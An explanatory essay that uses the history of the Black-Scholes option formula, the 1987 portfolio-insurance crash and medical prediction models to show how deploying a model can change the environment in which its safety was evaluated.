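# When deployed AI changes the environment it was tested in: lessons from option pricing for safety evaluation

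## What does it mean for a model to change its environment?

In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer or an outside assessor tests an AI system before release to judge whether it is safe enough to use. The system is then deployed in an environment, which here means everything outside it that affects its behavior and the consequences of that behavior: users, data, workflows, institutions, safeguards and other AI systems. Evaluators know that test conditions never match that environment exactly. A less familiar problem is that the system's use can change the environment. Once enough people rely on a model, their habits, prices or records may differ from what the evaluators expected, so a test that was sound at release can become outdated even if the model stays the same.

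Mathematical models had such effects long before AI systems were widely used. The best-documented case is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Market prices came to fit the formula after it was published in 1973 and stopped fitting it after the 1987 crash. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts that episode in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) and names the different ways in which using a model can change what it describes.

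### From test to use

Evaluators observe how a system behaves in a test, assume that the conditions of use resemble the test, and so expect similar behaviour in use. Nearly all the difficulty lies in that assumption about the conditions of use.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three requirements for inferring a model's behaviour in use from its test results. There must be enough trials to tell a signal from noise. The test inputs must represent the inputs that arrive in use. Good behaviour must also extend beyond the prompts in the test, so that a pass reflects a property of the model and not just practice at passing. More testing mainly helps with the first requirement. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred on average, requiring 299 prompts without a harmful answer keeps the chance of wrongly certifying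 it below five percent. But that figure applies only to the population of prompts the evaluators sampled, so testing more of them does not help if users send prompts of another kind.

Engineers evaluate a self-driving car for an "operational design domain", a stated range of places, roads, weather and traffic. If that range excludes snow, a good record within it is no evidence about how the car drives in snow. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim is incomplete without a description of the users and conditions it covers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that specifying a probability distribution over inputs does not establish that future interactions will follow it, so a safety claim also needs an argument that they will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)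 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between pre-release results and real-world performance, and holds that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how a system will perform in the real world.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast, which they could check against real traffic after release. The forecast assumes that people will have roughly the same kinds of conversations with the new model as they had with the old one.

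### Outside events and self-caused shift

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data or situations on which people built or tested a model and those it meets in use. If x stands for an input and y for the correct answer or the eventual outcome, there is a shift whenever

$$P_{\text{test}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y).$$

A model's inputs can change while their relation to the outcomes stays the same. The relation can also change while the inputs look the same, which is harder to notice. Either kind of shift may be harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that distance between two distributions does not by itself establish failure, because it matters which features changed and whether safe behaviour depended on them. A small change confined to rare, high-stakes cases can do damage that does not show up in average performance.

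Most discussions of shift concern changes caused by outside events. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes these from shifts caused by decisions based on the model, with examples from hospitals. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever software the hospital runs. A triage model, by contrast, may alter which patients arrive and when. A model that predicts readmission may go further and change how its inputs relate to the outcome. Doctors give extra follow-up care to the patients it flags, which keeps some of them well and weakens the old link between patients' characteristics and readmission. The triage and readmission examples are both cases of self-caused shift.

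A navigation app is an everyday example. Suppose the motorway is jammed each morning while a parallel road is nearly empty. A tester follows the app's advice, takes the side road and arrives ten minutes early. The test is accurate, but when a large share of the town's drivers install the app and all take the side road, the ten-minute saving disappears, even though the software and the roads haven't changed. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) models traffic around the Interstate 210 freeway and shows that travel times on the freeway and the side roads converge as more motorists use a routing app. The times become equal when about 17 percent of drivers use it, and at that point no driver can save time by switching roads.

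In real cities, the effect does not always run in one direction. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who followed commercial services' route recommendations from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten. At full adoption in heavy traffic, the number of road segments that carried any traffic fell by up to 14 percent. In Rome, carbon dioxide emissions per vehicle were lowest when 20 percent of drivers followed Bing Maps. At higher adoption the saving disappeared, and emissions eventually rose to as much as 9 percent above their level with no app. In Milan, however, Google Maps and TomTom kept cutting emissions up to full adoption, by 19 to 22 percent. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that spare capacity explains the difference, because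 the services sent cars onto lightly used major roads in Milan but onto already busy roads in Rome. A trial with one car, or a hundred, would not have shown these effects, because they hardly exist at that scale.

### What "performativity" adds

Sociologists call such effects "performative", a word the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin coined for utterances that do something instead of reporting something. Saying "I apologise", for example, is itself an apology. The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the word to economics, which in his view "performs, shapes and formats the economy". *Elaborating the notion of performativity* (Callon, 2009) extends it to scientific statements in general.

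Philosophers have objected to borrowing the term "performativity" in this way. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, points out that publishing a formula does not constitute a price in the way that saying "I apologise" constitutes an apology. For the formula to affect prices, people have to learn it, trust it, program it and trade on it, and each of those steps is ordinary cause and effect. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *New Left Review* (2018), fully accept this point. From here on, performativity means the capacity of a model or theory to affect, through its use, the thing it describes. Saying that a model is performative is therefore a causal claim, which can be false in any given case and needs causal evidence to support it.

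MacKenzie distinguishes four levels of it:

- **Use.** People employ the model in the activity it describes. A trader looks up a theoretical price. He calls this generic performativity.
- **Effect.** The use makes a difference, so that the activity would have gone otherwise without the model. This is effective performativity.
- **Self-confirming effect.** The use makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie's term is Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied beliefs that sustain themselves: a metal disc is money as long as people treat it as money.
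- **Self-undermining effect.** The use makes the world less like the model, which he calls counterperformativity.

A model can have an effect only if someone uses it. The last two are special kinds of effect, but many effects are neither. For example, a navigation app might lead people to drive more often, say at night on empty roads, without changing how accurate its predictions are.

Many claims that a model changed its environment fail because they show that people used the model but not that using it had an effect. MacKenzie's example is the celebrated use of game theory in American auctions of radio spectrum. Critics have in effect suggested that the theory was a gloss on a process that would have ended much the same way without it. Comparing the world before and after people adopted a model gives some evidence, but other things change in the same years, and MacKenzie warns that certainty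 is usually hard to reach.

### Why not just say "self-fulfilling prophecy"?

An older and better-known term is the "self-fulfilling prophecy". The sociologist Robert K. Merton, father of the Robert C. Merton whose name is on the option formula, introduced it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a story about a sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. The prophecy starts out false and provokes the behaviour that makes it true. Afterwards the people who believed the rumour cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right, so the episode "perpetuates a reign of error". A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

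MacKenzie wanted a different term from Merton's for three reasons. First, a prophecy works through belief, and models often do not need any. Once programmers have built a model into software, or managers into a procedure, it affects people who doubt it or have never heard of it. The driver on the side road, for example, need not have any opinion about routing algorithms. Second, a prophecy in Merton's sense is false or arbitrary at the start, and MacKenzie did not want to suggest that any formula could have become true if enough important people had endorsed it. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave half or double the value of an option. Traders who used it would have steadily lost money to those who did not, and the formula would soon have lost its influence. Third, he wanted a term that treated the self-confirming cases as part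 of a larger process, in which economics becomes part of how markets operate.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, treats Barnesian performativity as Merton's idea under another name, and counts the option formula as a prophecy that fulfilled itself for a time. Biggs's disagreement with MacKenzie is partly about labels, but MacKenzie's point about devices matters in practice, because correcting people's beliefs will not stop an effect that runs through software. Evaluators should also keep in mind Biggs's condition that, in a true self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some participants think their belief followed the facts when it helped to produce them.

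### Two ways to be misled

A self-undermining effect makes an old test result wrong for current users. The app did save its first tester ten minutes, but that result no longer predicts how much time the next driver will save. This kind of change tends to be detectable because the model's predictions become less accurate. Accuracy can also fall for a good reason, as when follow-up care keeps the patients flagged by the readmission model out of hospital.

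A self-confirming effect is more dangerous because test results can improve while the hazard stays the same or grows. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works through a case from cancer care. A hospital has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the new policy withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

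In an invented example with 100 patients in each group, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months when everyone is treated. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing group, so 60 of them still survive under the new policy. The fast-growing group is now untreated, and only 20 survive, so 20 more people die. The usual measure of discrimination, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. It rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, so a team monitoring only this number would report an improvement.

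van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases form a sizeable class even in a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and one treatment. The same mathematics yields beneficial models whose discrimination falls after deployment, so neither a rise nor a fall settles whether patients are better off. One also has to know what treatment they received before, and what it did for them. Checking calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, does not rescue the evaluator. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it begins to guide treatment has changed no outcomes at all, and so was useless for the decision.

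The feedback loop can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would reveal it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies a form of mechanical life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is under ten percent. These patients might include people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the machines later improve enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer uses the machines to treat them.

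### How far the comparison carries

Applying these ideas to AI safety relies on analogies with finance and, as above, medicine, and those analogies need testing. An option formula produces a number that anyone can compare with a market price. A chatbot or coding agent doesn't describe its users in that way, but its evaluation rests on assumptions about who will use it, for what, and with how much supervision, and its use can make those assumptions more or less accurate. The check that would have stopped traders from using a doubled option formula may also be weaker for AI, because traders who rely on a bad price lose their own money, while a flawed safety test can harm people who had no part in it.

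The effect may also be small. Williams and colleagues separated the forecasting error caused by their simulated setting from the error caused by changes in the conversations themselves. When they used conversations with GPT-5.2 to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, their worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, apparently because the simulation failed to reproduce the real setting. With a perfect simulation, the largest error from changes in the conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. The comparison covers single replies in ChatGPT, over the short interval between one model and its predecessor, and it does not separate changes the model caused from those caused by outside events.

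## How did option prices come to fit the formula?

The option formula gives a price that anyone can compare with the market price, so we can follow how well the model fitted the market over about fifteen years while people were using it. When organised options trading began in Chicago in 1973, market prices were well above the formula's. By the second half of the decade, the differences had become economically insignificant, as MacKenzie recounts in *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003). Traders may have gradually learned that the formula was right about risk, they may have brought prices into line by trading on it, or the market may have changed for other reasons at the same time. To tell these explanations apart, we need some idea of how the formula works.

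### Pricing an option by copying it

An option to buy is a call, an option to sell is a put, and the set price is the strike price. Take a share that trades at 100 dollars today, and a call on it with a strike price of 100 and a year to run. If the share ends the year at 130, the holder can buy it for 100 and gains 30. If it ends at 80, the holder does nothing and has lost only what the option cost. With S<sub>T</sub> for the final share price and K for the strike price, the call pays

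$$\max(S_T - K,\; 0).$$

The hard part is deciding what to pay for an option today. Earlier theorists had tried to account for what investors expected of the share and how much they disliked risk. The economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton found that they could leave both out, because a trader can copy the option with a mixture of shares and borrowed money, called a replicating portfolio.

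Suppose the share can end the year only at 120 or 80, so the call will pay 20 or nothing. The interest rate is 5 percent. A trader borrows 38.10 and buys half a share for 50, putting in 11.90 of their own money. At the end of the year, the trader owes 40 and the half share is worth 60 or 40, which leaves 20 or nothing, exactly what the call pays. The call should therefore cost 11.90, however likely the share is to rise. If it traded at 15, a trader could sell it, use 11.90 and the same loan to buy the half share, and keep the difference of 3.10 whatever the share did. Economists call this trade arbitrage and expect competition for the profit to remove the price difference.

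Real shares have more than two possible prices. The model treats the share price S as moving continuously and at random:

$$dS = \mu S\,dt + \sigma S\,dW.$$

Here μ is the average growth rate, σ is the volatility (the size of the random fluctuations), and dW is a tiny random step drawn from a bell curve. The logarithm of the price then follows a bell curve over any period, so economists call the price "lognormal". Very large moves are extremely rare under this assumption.

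Merton's version of the argument starts with a trader who holds one option, worth V, and sells a quantity Δ of borrowed shares against it. Itô's lemma, a rule of calculus for random movements, gives the change in the value of the whole position:

$$d(V-\Delta S) = \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 S^2 \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial S^2}\right)dt + \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial S} - \Delta\right)dS.$$

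If the trader keeps Δ equal to ∂V/∂S at every moment, the last term disappears and the risk goes with it. A riskless position can earn only the riskless interest rate r, since anything else would allow arbitrage. Setting the two equal gives the Black-Scholes equation:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 S^2 \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial S^2} + rS\frac{\partial V}{\partial S} - rV = 0.$$

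Physicists know it, MacKenzie notes, as a version of the equation for the spread of heat. For a call that the holder can exercise only at the end of its life of T years, on a share that pays no dividends, the solution is

$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2), \qquad d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T},$$

where N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

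For the one-year call, with the share and the strike price both at 100, interest at 5 percent and volatility at 20 percent, d<sub>1</sub> is 0.35 and d<sub>2</sub> is 0.15. The price is then

$$C = 100 \times 0.6368 - 95.12 \times 0.5596 \approx 10.45.$$

The first term, 63.68, is the cost of about 0.64 of a share. The second, 53.23, is the amount the trader borrows. If the share jumped to 110 the next day, the trader would have to raise the holding to about 0.80 of a share and keep adjusting it until the option expired.

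The copy is exact only under strong assumptions. Volatility has to stay constant, and share prices have to move lognormally, without sudden jumps. Trading has to cost nothing, because any fee would make continuous adjustment infinitely expensive. Traders must be able to borrow as much as they like at the riskless rate, and to sell borrowed shares ("short selling") without penalty. MacKenzie writes that in 1973 the assumptions about market conditions were "wildly unrealistic". Brokers charged high commissions. A Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit. People who lent shares to short sellers held the sale proceeds and passed on only part of the interest, or none. Black never found Merton's derivation entirely compelling, partly because of trading costs. He preferred the way he and Scholes had first derived the equation, from a model of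 how a share's expected return relates to its risk.

### Running the formula backwards

Anyone using the formula can look up the share price, the strike price, the time to expiry and the interest rate. Traders have to estimate the volatility, because it concerns fluctuations that have not happened yet. They can also work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility at which the formula gives that price, which is called the option's implied volatility. If the call in the example trades at 12.34, its implied volatility is 25 percent. There is only one answer, because a higher volatility always makes the formula's price higher.

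In the model, volatility is a property of the share and does not depend on the terms of an option, so all options on one share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility. At a volatility of 20 percent, one-year calls with strike prices of 90, 100 and 110 cost 16.70, 10.45 and 6.04. On a graph of implied volatility against strike price, all three lie on a flat line at 20 percent. If the 110 call traded at 8.03 instead, its implied volatility would be 25 percent and the line would tilt, a pattern called a volatility skew.

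Testing for a flat line is convenient because the tester does not have to know how much the share will really fluctuate. For the same reason, the test can miss an error that all the prices share. Suppose the share's true volatility is 40 percent. A fair price for the 100 call is then 18.02, and everyone who sells it at 10.45 is charging far too little. If all the other options are priced using the same mistaken volatility, the line is still flat.

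### Chicago after 1973

Options had existed for centuries but had a bad reputation. In the United States before 1973, brokers sold them one at a time, often to members of the public who could not easily compare contracts. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *New Left Review*, describe these options as typically "grossly overpriced" by the standards of the later theory. When the Chicago Board of Trade sought permission for an organised market, one regulator compared options to "marijuana and thalidomide". The new market, the Chicago Board Options Exchange, opened on 26 April 1973, at almost the same time as the formula's publication. It offered standard contracts that professional traders could both buy and sell.

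Mathew Gladstein, of the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, had contracted with Scholes and Merton for theoretical prices in time for the opening. On the first day, call options traded at 30 to 40 percent above those prices. Gladstein called Scholes in a panic and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked and assured him that the model was right. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money so that he could sell options, which he now regarded as overpriced.

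The first systematic comparisons only modestly supported the formula. Black and Scholes tested it on the old New York market, using a broker's diaries, and found an approximate fit. Sellers generally got higher prices than the formula implied, and the size of the error depended on the share's volatility. Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, then found that early prices on the Chicago exchange were further from the formula than the New York prices had been. These results count against the idea that the formula merely described what traders were already doing.

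Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, and traders sometimes simply quoted prices from the sheets. The instructions that came with the service also taught a trade called "spreading". The subscriber looked for two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, bought the one with the lower implied volatility and sold the other. In the example above, a spreader would buy the 100 call at 10.45, an implied volatility of 20 percent, and sell the 110 call at 8.03, an implied volatility of 25 percent. Buying pushes the first price up and selling pushes the second down. If enough people do this, the two implied volatilities converge and the line flattens. The spreader doesn't need an opinion about the share's true volatility, because the trade depends only on how the two options are priced relative to each other.

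Traders also began to talk in terms of implied volatility. At O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago trading firm set up in 1977, a manager would tell the morning meeting that the firm had bought too much volatility the day before, or needed to buy more. A single share could have dozens of options with different strike prices and expiry dates, and implied volatility let traders compare them all on one scale.

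Over the same years, trading conditions moved closer to the formula's assumptions, partly because of the formula itself. The clearest case is borrowing, which the model assumed was unrestricted. Market makers, the professionals who stand ready to buy and sell options, need to hold shares as a hedge. According to MacKenzie, regulators exempted them from Regulation T's borrowing limits as long as their holdings stayed close to the formula's hedging ratio, Δ, so they could buy those shares entirely with borrowed money. Trading costs also fell, but the formula was at most a minor influence compared with new technology and growing political support for free markets.

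The formula also made options respectable. Burton Rissman, the exchange's counsel, recalled that in the late 1960s and early 1970s its founders constantly faced the charge that options were gambling. Black and Scholes's work let them talk about hedging and efficient pricing, and after that, he said, "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options." MacKenzie suggests that the formula also helped the market keep growing by lowering prices. Earlier booms in options trading had faded, arguably because options cost too much to be worth buying. The formula and a method of hedging gave sellers the confidence to charge less.

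### How good was the fit?

The economist Mark Rubinstein carried out the best-known tests, using trades and quotes for the 30 most active classes of options in Chicago between August 1976 and August 1978. A central question was whether options on the same share had the same implied volatility at different strike prices. If the formula was right, a graph of implied volatility against strike price would be a flat line. MacKenzie and Bamford write that the model "broadly passed", but Rubinstein found statistically significant departures from the flat line. Mixon reports in *Option markets and implied volatility* (2009) that at any one time the line tended to tilt the same way for different shares, and that the tilt later reversed. Random pricing errors would not tilt the line the same way for many shares at once, so something the formula left out was affecting them together. A fixed mistake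 in the formula would probably not explain why the tilt reversed.

The closest fit came later and in a different market, for options on the S&P 500 share index. *Mispricing of S&P 500 Index Options* (Constantinides, Jackwerth and Perrakis, 2004) summarises the evidence. Rubinstein found in 1994 that implied volatility had been flat across strike prices from April 1986, when exchange trading in these options began, until the crash of October 1987. Jackwerth and Rubinstein later worked out the probability distribution of future index levels that the option prices implied, and found that it was close to lognormal before the crash. This is the best evidence that prices came to match the model, but it covers only eighteen months in one market. By 1986, traders had spent more than a decade using the formula to find options whose prices differed from the formula's and to trade the difference away.

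### Formula or exchange?

In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and the sociologist Yuval Millo argued that option theory succeeded because traders used it in arbitrage and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered price patterns that already existed. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, explains why it is hard to set the right standard of proof for such a claim. Markets consist of things people do, so in a sense people "perform" any market, but that is true by definition and not very interesting. The opposite extreme, which MacKenzie rejects, is that influential people could have made any formula come true. The claim worth testing is that prices moved towards this particular formula because people were using it.

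Mixon, who worked at the bank Société Générale, looked for evidence from a hundred years before the formula. In the 1870s, New York brokers sold one-month options at a fixed price of a dollar a share plus commission, and buyer and seller bargained over the strike price instead. The newspaper *Commercial and Financial Chronicle* printed quotations most weeks from January 1873 to June 1875. Mixon converted the quotations for 17 stocks, mostly railways, into implied volatilities and compared them with those of the 20 stocks with the most actively traded options in Chicago from 2001 to 2004.

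Seven regularities that economists had documented in modern markets appear in both periods. Implied volatility was usually higher than realised volatility, the amount by which the shares actually fluctuated. Options on more volatile shares cost more, and implied volatility tended to rise when a share's price fell. Both periods also had a skew, but in the 1870s it changed from negative to positive and back, while the modern skew was always negative. Traders also had a rough version of the formula's hedge. In 1902 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that London dealers who sold a call would immediately buy half the shares it covered. For the call in the example above, the formula's hedge is 0.64 of the shares.

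This is good evidence that much of the behavior of option prices does not depend on the formula. It is weaker evidence about the years from 1976 to 1987, because both of Mixon's samples fall outside them. The formula could still have flattened the line for a time between the skews of 1874 and 2003. If anything, those skews make the flat line of 1986 look more unusual, and so more in need of a special explanation.

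The level of prices did change between the two periods. In the 1870s implied volatility averaged 49.7 percent and realised volatility 24.7 percent, so buyers were paying for twice as much fluctuation as they got. In the modern sample the averages are 43.1 and 37.8 percent. To find out when the gap narrowed, Mixon followed one company's options, those of McDonald's, from 1971 to 1990. Implied volatility exceeded realised volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the Chicago exchange opened and 1.2 points afterwards. If knowledge of the formula had been the main cause, one might expect the gap to have started narrowing before the exchange opened, as word of the formula spread, but it did not. There is weaker evidence of a further fall after regulators cut the margin requirement for market makers from 50 to 25 percent, but McDonald's shares were just then recovering from a year-long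 slump, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Mixon concludes that the opening of the exchange was "the major driver" of the fall in prices. Competition is an obvious reason, since dealers could no longer charge what they liked once other professionals could sell the same contract. The McDonald's data cover only one company, though, and their source changes from dealers' newspaper advertisements to exchange trading when the exchange opens. Traders also began using the formula at that time, so we can't separate the two causes by timing alone. Mixon credits both and concludes that a self-confirming effect did occur.

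MacKenzie concedes much of this. He and Bamford accept in *New Left Review* that nobody can be certain how much of the fall in prices came from the model and how much from the new market structure. They also accept that traders did not simply apply the published formula. Traders had to supply their own estimates of volatility, and most contracts on the new exchanges differed from the kind the standard solution covers. MacKenzie and Bamford think a narrower effect on prices is most likely. They hypothesize that spreading reduced the differences in implied volatility between options on the same share, and so helped the model pass Rubinstein's tests.

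The narrower claim is also easier to believe. Competition can explain why options became cheaper, but it gives no particular reason why options with different strike prices should line up on a scale that comes from the formula, whereas spreading does. Black's instructions and the traders' recollections are good evidence that people used the formula for spreading. They do not show how far the line would have tilted if nobody had, which we would need to know to measure the effect.

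### Agreement on prices and the truth about risk

A simpler explanation for the fit is that the formula was the correct way to price options and traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie replies that the fit got worse again after 1987, which one would not expect if traders had merely learned the correct method. His reply is not conclusive, because a formula can suit one period and not the next, but anyone who prefers the simpler explanation has to explain what changed.

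Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, makes a different objection, that the formula never became self-fulfilling. The formula rests on a theory of how share prices move, and agreement among option traders never made share prices move that way. Brisset takes the crash of 1987 as proof. The point about shares is hard to dispute. Even if every option on a share trades at an implied volatility of 20 percent, the share can fluctuate by more or less than that, and it can lose a fifth of its value in a day.

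MacKenzie agrees that the assumption of lognormal price movements did not become more realistic, though the assumptions of cheap trading and easy borrowing did. The two differ mainly over how much of the world has to match a model before the effect counts as self-confirming. Option prices did come to resemble the model's, at least relative to one another, and trading conditions moved partway towards its assumptions, but share prices behaved as they had before. For anyone who had sold options and was relying on the formula's hedge, the behaviour of share prices mattered most, because the hedge works only if they move in steps small enough for the trader to keep adjusting it.

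Constantinides and colleagues provide evidence that prices can match the formula and still be wrong. They used the index's returns from 1928 to 1985 to estimate what investors could reasonably have expected. They then checked whether option prices allowed a trade that cost nothing overall and would have benefited any investor who prefers more wealth to less and dislikes risk. No such trade should exist if the options are correctly priced. Before the crash, prices followed the formula reasonably well but failed this test, even when the calculation allowed for realistic trading costs.

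Their method is limited because it treats returns in every period as independent draws from the same distribution, which rules out calm and turbulent spells. If investors in 1986 had good reason to expect a calm year, the prices may have been more sensible than they appear. Constantinides and colleagues also ask whether the formula fitted before the crash because a crash was unlikely, or because people in the market wrongly believed that it was. Option prices would have looked the same in either case, so we cannot tell which from the flat line.

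So a good fit can show that people agree with a model without showing that the model's account of risk is true. Traders in Chicago used the formula to find mispriced options, and economists then used the same formula to check whether any options were mispriced. A supervisor who examined index options in the summer of 1987 would have found that their prices closely matched the formula, and might have concluded that traders understood the market's risks. To test that conclusion, the supervisor would have needed data that option traders had not already brought into line with the formula, such as the record of share prices going back to 1929.

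## Why did the fit break down in 1987?

By the mid-1980s, pension funds and other institutions were also using the formula's hedging rule to protect their shares against a fall, a strategy called portfolio insurance. The economist Hayne Leland had thought of it in 1976. A fund can limit its losses by buying puts (options to sell), but they are expensive. Leland realised that a fund could instead copy a put by trading in the way Black, Scholes and Merton had described.

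### Copying a put

Take the same inputs as in the earlier price example, with the share and the strike price both at 100 and a year to run. The formula gives a price of 5.57 for the put. The number of shares in the copy is

$$\Delta_{\text{put}} = N(d_1) - 1,$$

which is −0.36 when the share stands at 100. The minus sign means a short position, so the copy consists of 0.36 of a share sold and some cash earning interest. A fund that already owns the share can simply sell 0.36 of it and keep the rest.

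If the price drops to 90, the short position has to grow to 0.57, and if it drops to 80, to 0.78 (ignoring the passage of time). A 20 percent fall therefore requires the fund to sell about 0.42 more of each insured share. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, reported that a typical portfolio insurance model required selling over 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall. That is almost the same as in this example, where a 10 percent fall requires selling 0.21 of a share.

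Most insurers sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of different shares. The selling still reached the stock market because, when futures became cheap relative to shares, other traders called index arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares.

### From one fund to many

A fund with $10 million of insured shares would sell less than $5 million worth during a 20 percent fall. Nobody would notice those sales, because about $20 billion of New York shares and S&P 500 futures changed hands on an average day in the month before the crash (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023, *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*).

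The formula assumes that traders can buy or sell any amount without moving the price, so its equation for the share price has no term for hedgers' trades. This assumption is nearly true for one small fund, but when many funds follow the same rule, their sales push the price down, and the rule then requires them all to sell again.

A rough calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose insurers cover a fraction f of the market and sell 2 percent of the insured shares for every 1 percent fall in price, as in the example. Suppose also that selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by m percent. Each 1 percent fall then causes a further fall of g = 2fm percent, which causes another, and so on. If g is less than 1, the rounds of selling shrink and the total is

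$$\text{total fall} = \frac{\text{initial fall}}{1-g}.$$

In October 1987 f was about 3 percent. If m is 1, g is 0.06 and a 10 percent fall becomes 10.6 percent. If m is 10, g is 0.6 and the same fall becomes 25 percent. Once g reaches 1, the selling stops only when new buyers arrive or the insurers give up. The calculation leaves out factors such as bargain hunters and traders who sell ahead of the insurers, but most of the later debate about the crash was in effect about the value of m.

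### The crash

Share prices had been rising for five years, and portfolio insurance may have contributed. The Task Force found that pension funds that adopted it typically put more of their money into shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly. The assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987, to between $60 billion and $90 billion.

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, after news of an unexpectedly large trade deficit and of a bill in Congress to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down about 10 percent. Insurers had sold less than 4 billion dollars of shares, when their own models called for at least 12 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly, and still learned over the weekend that it should sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could guess that insurers had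 more to sell, and some sold first in the hope of buying back at lower prices.

On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent, more than on any day in 1929. The S&P 500 index fell about 20 percent and its futures fell 29 percent. Portfolio insurers sold about 1.7 billion dollars of shares directly and futures equivalent to another 4 billion dollars. Those futures sales were over 40 percent of futures volume, excluding trading by the exchange's own floor traders. The insurers' total sales were still a small fraction of what their models required. Leland recalled his firm's futures trader warning that day that making all the required sales would drive prices to zero.

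Jackwerth and Rubinstein (1996), in *Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices*, put the probability of the fall in the futures at 10<sup>−160</sup> if prices move lognormally. A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. A volatility of 20 percent a year means a typical daily movement of about 1.3 percent, and the logarithm of the futures price fell by about 27 times that. A higher estimate of volatility does not make the model fit, since doubling it still gives a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>.

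The copied put also fails when prices drop suddenly. If the share in the example drops from 100 to 80 before the fund can trade, the short position of 0.36 gains 7.26. A real put would have gained 11.41, so the fund falls 4.15 short on every share it thought it had insured.

The losses nearly stopped the futures market from reopening. On a normal evening, traders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange who had lost money paid about $120 million to those who had gained. On the night of the crash, MacKenzie recounts, they owed twenty times as much, and the exchange's bank agreed to cover the last missing payments three minutes before currency futures trading was due to start.

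### How much of the fall did portfolio insurance cause?

The Task Force had records of individual transactions, and concluded that mechanical selling by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds played a prominent role. It estimated that the insurers' formulas called for sales of 20 to 30 billion dollars within a few days. The events of Tuesday 20 October were close to an experiment. At 12:15 the Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading, which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the halt also prevented buyers from choosing cheap futures over shares, and removed the alarming futures price from their screens.

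Some of the same report's figures point the other way. Mutual funds sold more shares in New York on the Monday than portfolio insurers did, about 2.2 billion dollars against 1.7 billion. London was down 10 percent by midday, before New York had opened. (A storm had closed the London market on Friday, so part of that drop was a delayed response to Friday's fall in New York.)

The main objection is that the insurers sold too little to explain the fall. Leland and Mark Rubinstein, who had earlier tested the formula on Chicago prices, pointed out that insurers' sales on 19 October came to only 0.2 percent of the value of the stock market, and asked whether sales that small could lower prices by 20 percent. The economist Merton Miller argued that no study of how share prices respond to sales supported such a large effect. Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz calculated from a theoretical model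 that the insurers' effect would have been about a hundredth of the actual fall. Miller and Richard Roll looked instead for an explanation in economic news, but nobody has found news that would obviously justify a fall of that size.

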